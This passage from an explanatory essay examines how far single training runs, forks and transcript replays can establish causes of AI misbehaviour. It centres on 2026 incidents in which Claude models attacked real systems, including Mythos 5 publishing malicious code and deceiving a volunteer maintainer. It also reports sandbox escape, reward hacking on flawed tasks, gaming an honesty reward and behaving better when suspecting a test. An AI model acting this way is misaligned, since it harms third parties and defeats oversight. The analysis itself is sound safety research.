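| About 1% added documents on misaligned AI | 1 | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on aligned AI | 1 | 9% | 6% |

Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and the researchers could do only one per arm. Their error bars cover eight question formats, not different seeds, so they don't show how much a second run would differ.

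A rough calculation helps separate the stronger results from the weaker ones. In the refusal experiment, the standard deviation of average failure rates across pretraining runs was 2.7 points. If the standard deviation here were 3 points, two runs on identical data would differ by 6 points or more about 16% of the time, and by 14 points or more about 0.1% of the time. The true standard deviation could be larger, since this is a different test on different models.

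The 36-point drop from documents about aligned AI is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. Results from other models support it, including some that were given such documents only in the last 9% or the last 1% of training before post-training. The six-point rise from documents about misaligned AI is much weaker evidence. It didn't appear on the held-back questions, and after identical post-training, the model trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text.

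Removing the text about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points, probably more than chance alone would produce. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI, and the researchers replaced it with repeats of the remaining text. The result therefore doesn't show that removing stories about misaligned AI in particular caused the drop.

Adding data and removing it also test different things. If adding the forum posts to a sound procedure produces a model that gives bad medical advice, the posts can cause the failure, but the original failed model may have learned it elsewhere. Removing the posts from the original procedure tests whether the failure depended on them. If the failure persists, the posts may still have contributed, because other documents might have been enough to cause it without them.

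OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI, using document sets from Tice and colleagues. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training. OpenAI again did one run per condition.

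On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one chat test, the model that had read about misaligned AI behaved better than the one that had read about aligned AI.

With one run per arm, chance could have hidden a moderate effect in the agent tests or produced the reversal in the chat test. Repeating only the reasoning training from the same three starting points would show how much the results of that stage vary. The experiment is good evidence against a very large effect on agents from this particular training, but a smaller effect is still possible.

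### Estimates from a single run

An investigator can sometimes estimate a counterfactual without retraining. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) estimate how much better a model predicts a group of texts because it trained on them. Since developers shuffle the data, the model trains on each text at a random point. The researchers use this as a natural experiment, comparing texts the model has just trained on with texts it never trains on.

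Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-probability that the model at checkpoint $c$ assigns to texts it trains on at step $g$, and let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the average for held-out texts. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

Suppose the average for the trained texts rises from −300 to −270 after the model trains on them, while the average for held-out texts rises from −310 to −298 over the same period. The model improved by 30 on the first group and 12 on the second, so training on the texts accounts for 18 of the 30. The other 12 would have happened anyway.

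The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, and that training on a text has no effect before it happens. If both assumptions hold, it estimates the effect for this particular model. Retraining many times with different seeds would instead give the average effect for models of this design.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights. Larger models memorized texts more strongly and for longer. By the end of the first pass through the data, memorization had disappeared for many of the earlier texts and was strongest for the most recent ones. This is one reason the position of the forum posts in training could matter.

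The method gives averages for groups of texts, so it can't show the effect of a single document. It also measures only how well the model predicts those texts. It could show that the model remembered the forum posts, but not that they caused the bad medical advice. To show that, the investigator would need, for comparison, conversations that the posts could not have affected, and a general habit learned from the posts, such as distrust of doctors, might affect all conversations. The same problem can make the memorization estimate too low. If training on the posts also helps the model predict similar held-out texts, the method counts that improvement as something that would have happened anyway.

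Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in one pretraining run instead of using a separate run for each. They retrained OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the data. In one experiment, they inserted answers to test questions, and in another, they inserted documents that taught the model to reveal its prompt when given a trigger phrase. They compared the retrained model with the original OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the changes. Five of the experiments repeated earlier work, and all five broadly reproduced the earlier findings.

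The main risk is that one experiment changes the result of another. To test for this before the full run, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a separate copy of an existing checkpoint on each experiment's data and measured the outcomes of all the experiments on every copy. They also trained a copy on all the data at once. None of the ten experiments significantly affected another's outcome, although the test was unsuitable for one of them. The test can detect interference. For example, when they inserted answers from an easy science test, accuracy on a harder one rose by 6.2 points.

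The method works best for narrow effects that would rarely arise otherwise, such as a response to an invented trigger phrase. It would not work for ten batches of posts that might all encourage bad medical advice, because nobody could tell which batch was responsible. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior. A brief test from one checkpoint might also miss interactions that take longer to develop. All ten experiments share one run, so the same chance events affect them all. The developer has to plan the experiments before training, so they can help with the next model but not with one that has already failed.

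### Checking attribution scores by retraining

Training data attribution can produce a list of suspect documents without retraining, but researchers still have to check its accuracy. The standard check is the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, they draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each with several seeds, average the outputs over the seeds, and calculate the rank correlation between these averages and the attribution method's predictions.

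Chance variation between runs makes a good method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how to correct for this. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance that the choice of data causes. If $\rho$ is the true correlation and the researchers average over $R$ seeds per subset, they will on average observe about

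$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The formula is for ordinary correlation, and the paper converts the result to rank correlation. For a small image classifier, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. For a fine-tuned BERT, $\lambda$ was 0.19, so a perfect method would score 0.92 even with one seed.

With at least two seeds per subset, the researchers can estimate the variance between seeds and subtract its effect. This let them estimate the usual five-seed score just as accurately with one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings. When they also corrected an error that comes from using few subsets, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score as 96 had before. The largest model in these tests was GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, so the check still takes far too much compute for a frontier model.

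A high corrected score shows that a method predicts the average effect of the data well, but single runs can still be unpredictable. With a $\lambda$ of 3.43, chance accounts for 77% of the variation between single retrained models. The check also uses random halves of the data, so it doesn't directly test whether a method can pick out one harmful batch.

An investigator can test suspect documents more directly by removing the highest-scoring ones and retraining with several seeds, then doing the same with randomly chosen documents as a control. If the failure rate drops only when the suspect documents are removed, that is good evidence that they contribute to the failure as a group, even if some individual scores are wrong.

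| Method | Question it answers | Runs needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork from one checkpoint | What does a later change do to a run that has reached this state? | Several continuations with and without the change | It misses earlier causes, and the effect can depend on the checkpoint |
| Replays from many checkpoints | When did the failure become likely in this run? | Many continuations from each checkpoint | It finds a stretch of training, not the cause within it |
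| Small models | Does the data make the failure more likely in small models? | Dozens of cheap runs | The failure may appear only in large models |
| Retraining with data added or removed | Can the data produce the failure, or does the procedure need it? | Several per arm, though large studies often have one | With one run per arm, chance can imitate or hide an effect |
| Comparing seen and unseen texts in one run | How much better does this model predict texts because it trained on them? | No new runs, but saved checkpoints | It doesn't measure effects on other behavior |
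| Many experiments in one run | What does each planned change do in this run? | One, plus a comparison model and short tests | The experiments may affect each other |
| Attribution with limited retraining | Which documents affect the behavior, and are the scores reliable? | Dozens of subsets with at least two seeds each, or a few runs without the top suspects | Good average predictions may not hold for one model or one batch |

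## What recent investigations of frontier models could establish

In 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems during several tests of their hacking skills. Investigators later made causal claims about the test setup, what the model read during the test, and its training. They could check the first two kinds of claim without retraining a model, but for claims about training they had at most one trained model for each training condition.

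The most detailed investigation is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents involving four of its Claude models. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that real machines installed, while repeatedly calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

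### Claims about the test setup

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is unusually well supported for a claim about a single failure, because every such attack needs a network connection, whatever the model's training seed.

The words "as intended" do not quite guarantee the claim, because a model might break out of a correctly configured environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had done so in another evaluation, using an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations found no such escape from its sandboxes (sealed test environments). The claim is therefore certain for an environment with no way out, and very probable for one that is only configured correctly. It covers only the attacks, since isolation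 would not have changed the model's tendency to reason as it did.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, except that it had granted internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

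The institute lists as one contributing factor a misconfigured prompt that in some runs led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. It adds that this doesn't fully explain the behavior, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. So the behavior can occur without the faulty prompt, but the prompt may still have caused it in the runs that had it. Comparing the failure rates with the two prompts would show how much the faulty one mattered, and this only requires running the finished model again.

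Even those reruns can be misleading if they share a live internet. Nine of 43 runs failed (21%), with a 95% interval of about 11 to 35% if the runs were independent. But one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so a chance event in one run could affect later runs. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty.

### Replaying a finished model

Both organizations also used resampling, in which a trained model continues a transcript many times from a chosen point. The investigator can edit the transcript first, for example by adding a warning, and see how often the model's actions change. The weights are the same in every replay, so chance in training can't explain a difference in behavior between the edited and unedited transcripts.

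One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an unreleased research model that broke into an outside system, recognized the name of a real company and stopped. Its transcript suggests that recognizing a real company was enough to stop it. Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, with these results:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
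| Company's details made to look fake | 0% |
| Neutral text added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Text added saying that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Text added saying that the environment is real | 100% |

Stopping at that point was therefore unlikely even for the same model with the same history. Someone who read only the original transcript might have trusted a safeguard that worked about one time in 18.

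The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would stop within 100 more actions 43% of the time and within 500 more actions 94% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also writes that the model would not have stopped if it had kept seeing evidence that the company was fake. How well the 0% supports this depends on the number of replays. If the edit had no effect, there would still be about a 6% chance that all of 50 replays continued. If 200 replays all continued, the true stopping rate would be below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Taking the original 5.5% as exact, the probability that the stop depended on the realistic details would then be at least 0.73. The contrast between 100% and 0% in the last two rows is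 much clearer, but it shows the effect of putting a conclusion into the model's reasoning rather than the effect of showing it evidence.

To test whether Mythos 5 attacked its targets because it believed they were simulated, Anthropic added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan. The model then noted that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time. An unambiguous statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

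Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the user reminded it, immediately before the next action, which systems were in scope. It stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of replays with added evidence that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. So the attack probably depended on the absence of a clear prohibition, and hardly at all on a mistake about whether the company existed.

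These are claims about single failures, and the replays support them fairly well because everything before the edit stays the same. But the model still sees its earlier misbehavior, which may encourage it to continue, and another Claude model simulates the results of its actions. So a clear instruction at the start might have worked better or worse than the replays suggest.

The institute replayed its own incident, in which Mythos 5 used deception to try to get malicious code into a volunteer's software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, edited the summary of earlier work that the agent continued from. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. For each model, they ran 25 replays at each of nine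 levels of clarification, 225 in total.

When asked separately, with about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications. A model that continued less than 89% of the time would continue in all 25 replays less than 5% of the time. So the attack didn't depend on Mythos 5 being unable to recognize that its target was real.

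When the researchers added an explicit section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays. Without that section it practically always continued, so the two bounds on the probability of necessity, here the chance that the prohibition would have stopped this attack, nearly coincide. If the replays represent the incident well, that chance is about 88% (roughly 70 to 96%, given only 25 replays).

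Every replay uses the same trained model, so replays can show that a warning would have changed what Mythos 5 did, but not whether a second training run would have produced a model that needed the warning. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested models on 100 "seeds", but in their paper a seed is a description of a scenario, not a random seed used in training. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of 500 simulated runs, five for each scenario, but all 500 used the same weights.

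### The search for a cause in Mythos 5's training

Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for a model's tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify its actions. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly judged only about 1% of the results of its actions to come from real systems. Separate copies of the model, which saw those results one at a time and without the history, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. Anthropic searched for the cause in training but found no definitive one.

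Anthropic first looked for similar reasoning in the reinforcement learning data. An automated classifier flagged mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. Anthropic infers that the training tasks don't seem to reward the habit directly. But the overall rate could fall even if some tasks reward the habit, because others could discourage it.

Anthropic also found a pattern closer to the incident, in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts in some computer-use tasks on the grounds that the setting was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes, and some of the tasks were broken so that the intended solution was unavailable. Within the affected groups of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Claude Opus 5, a later model, had a higher late rate of 0.21% but showed much less biased reasoning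 in tests, so the rate in training is a poor guide to the finished model. A fork without these tasks could show whether they contributed, but Anthropic does not report one.

The next possible cause was a deliberate change by Anthropic. Some reinforcement learning tasks, which the company calls alignment environments, teach a model to respect limits. One kind gives the model an impossible task and rewards it only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of alignment environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the run-to-run variation Anthropic had seen before. Employees found this version much more usable, and the company released it.

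This comparison can't show what effect the alignment environments had, because the second version also added rewards that penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. That penalty could plausibly make a model less likely to stop and ask whether a target is in scope. Also, with only one model per version, a difference within normal variation is compatible with no effect, a modest benefit or a modest harm.

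After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained a fork with more alignment environments. It scored the models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best:

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Fork with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

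After the checkpoint, the fork improved by 2.4 points and the released model by 1.1, so the estimated effect of the extra environments is the difference, 1.3 points.

Anthropic describes this comparison as using "12 seeds", which are almost certainly evaluation scenarios. It describes the same test as 12 simulated scenarios, each run five times, for 60 conversations per model, and Järviniemi and colleagues use "seed" in the same sense with a version of the same testing tool. If so, each arm of the comparison has only one trained model, and Anthropic's claim that the reduction is significant can mean only that the two finished models differ.

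Whether the extra environments caused the difference depends on how much this score varies between forks trained in the same way. Anthropic hasn't published that figure, but it's easy to calculate how often chance alone would separate two such forks by at least 1.3 points:

| Standard deviation between identically trained forks | Chance of a gap of 1.3 points or more |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.2% |
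| 0.5 points | 7% |
| 1 point | 36% |

These figures leave out the noise from having only 60 conversations per model. Two more forks in each arm would show at least roughly which row applies.

The scenarios may also favor the fork. Anthropic designed them to draw out biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other released models, so they may target weaknesses that the fork happens not to share. This advantage is probably small. In Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, prompts chosen because they worked on one model worked almost equally well on another from the same pretraining run, though that experiment involved no reinforcement learning. A bigger concern is that the alignment environments resemble the test. Both can involve a task with no permitted solution, so the fork may have learned to be careful in such exercises without becoming equally careful elsewhere.

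Anthropic concludes from this evidence that removing the early environments "likely did contribute" to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with more recent models. The fork gives moderate support to the type-level claim that training on such environments reduces biased reasoning. The claim about the removal has weaker support, because the environments Anthropic added to the fork were later and broader than the few it had removed, which might have had a much smaller effect.

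Anthropic does not report running the new test on the version trained with the early environments, but if it still has that version, it could do so without any retraining. A score near 4 would suggest that those environments had little effect on biased reasoning, while a score near 3 would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. The changed rewards would still confound the comparison, and there would still be only one model per arm, but the test would at least concern the environments that Anthropic removed.

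"Likely" is fair if the claim is that removing the early environments made biased reasoning somewhat worse. There is no evidence that Mythos 5 would have behaved well in the incident if they had been kept. Anthropic doesn't claim this, and it recalls that both versions misbehaved in similar ways at slightly different rates. Isolation from the internet would have prevented the attack for either version and any training seed.

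### Why later models behaved better

In a simulated version of the incidents, Anthropic's automated tester recorded a severely harmful action in 82% of Mythos 5's 150 runs, compared with 31% of runs for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates support a counterfactual claim about replacing one finished model with another. If a simulated run with Mythos 5 included a severely harmful action, the probability that it would not have included one with Mythos 5.1 is between 0.60 and 0.82.

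Recent investigations don't show which training change improved the later models. Anthropic suggests that updated reinforcement learning and alignment environments did, but the models' scores followed different paths during training. Opus 5's biased reasoning score fell from 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.9 early and 1.6 at the end, so it already had most of its advantage over Mythos 5 at the first measurement. Anything Anthropic changed before that point could have contributed to that advantage.

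The later models may also have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. In the institute's simulations, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, and they say they know too little about the training to identify causes with high confidence. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

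The same question applies to the fork with more alignment environments. Anthropic could check whether the fork mentions that it is being tested more often than the released Mythos 5 does, and whether its advantage remains in conversations where it doesn't mention this. The check wouldn't be decisive, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

### Deliberately training on flawed tasks

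Anthropic also suspects that training tasks a model can pass by cheating contributed to the incidents. To study their effect, it trained a Claude model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then ran the same simulated attack scenarios on this model, on the model before the extra training, and on several released models.

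In one scenario, modeled on an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face, the deliberately trained model carried out an attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models Anthropic tested ever did. The comparison with the earlier checkpoint makes differences in pretraining an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic describes only one model trained this way and no control that received an equal amount of training on sound tasks. The experiment is good evidence that extensive training on flawed tasks can produce such behavior, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often such training does so.

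It supports fewer conclusions about Mythos 5. Flawed tasks made up a far smaller share of that model's training, and it never carried out the simulated Hugging Face attack, although it did worst in the scenario based on its own incident. To learn whether flawed tasks contributed to that behavior, Anthropic would have to retrain Mythos 5 without them and keep the rest of its training the same.

Anthropic came close to such an experiment in February 2026, while training an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to an imagined reviewer and add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, fixed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the habits appeared. This was a sensible repair, but to test what caused the habits, Anthropic would also have needed to resume from that checkpoint with the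 old environments and see whether the habits came back.

### OpenAI's goblins

In a less harmful case, OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to training for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. Its evidence comes from usage data, reward scores and training curves.

In the usage data, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT. This shows where the habit was concentrated, but it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the personality's instructions. Those instructions asked for playful language, which could have produced some of the mentions without any special training.

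The reward scores are more direct evidence. OpenAI compared responses to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses that mentioned the creatures. This could plausibly have strengthened the habit, but those responses may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested the effect of the word itself, without retraining, by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the response again.

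OpenAI also used the training curves to explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy personality. It applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the other. The curves fit this explanation well, but they would also fit another influence that raised both rates at once, such as fine-tuning data that mentioned goblins. OpenAI did find many examples with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

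The habit's persistence from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 does not rule out an accident of one training run. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's own responses can become fine-tuning data and make the habit stronger. If one model's responses also end up in the next model's data, a chance preference from a single run could pass through several generations. Agreement between those generations would then be weaker evidence against an accident than agreement between the same number of independent runs.

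OpenAI does not report rerunning training without the reward while keeping everything else the same. Withdrawing the Nerdy personality reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses, but the withdrawal didn't require changing the model's weights, so the reduction shows only what happened when users could no longer select that personality.

Even so, the claim that the reward encouraged mentions of goblins is well supported, because the scores show that the reward pushed in that direction and the habit was strongest where the reward applied. The claim that GPT-5.5 would have been free of the habit without the reward is much less certain, since the fine-tuning data could have produced it too. This would be one of the easier training claims to test. OpenAI could train copies of a checkpoint from before the personality training, some with the reward and some without, and use the same fine-tuning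 data for all of them. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, and if the reward matters as much as OpenAI believes, a handful of runs in each group should be enough to show its effect.
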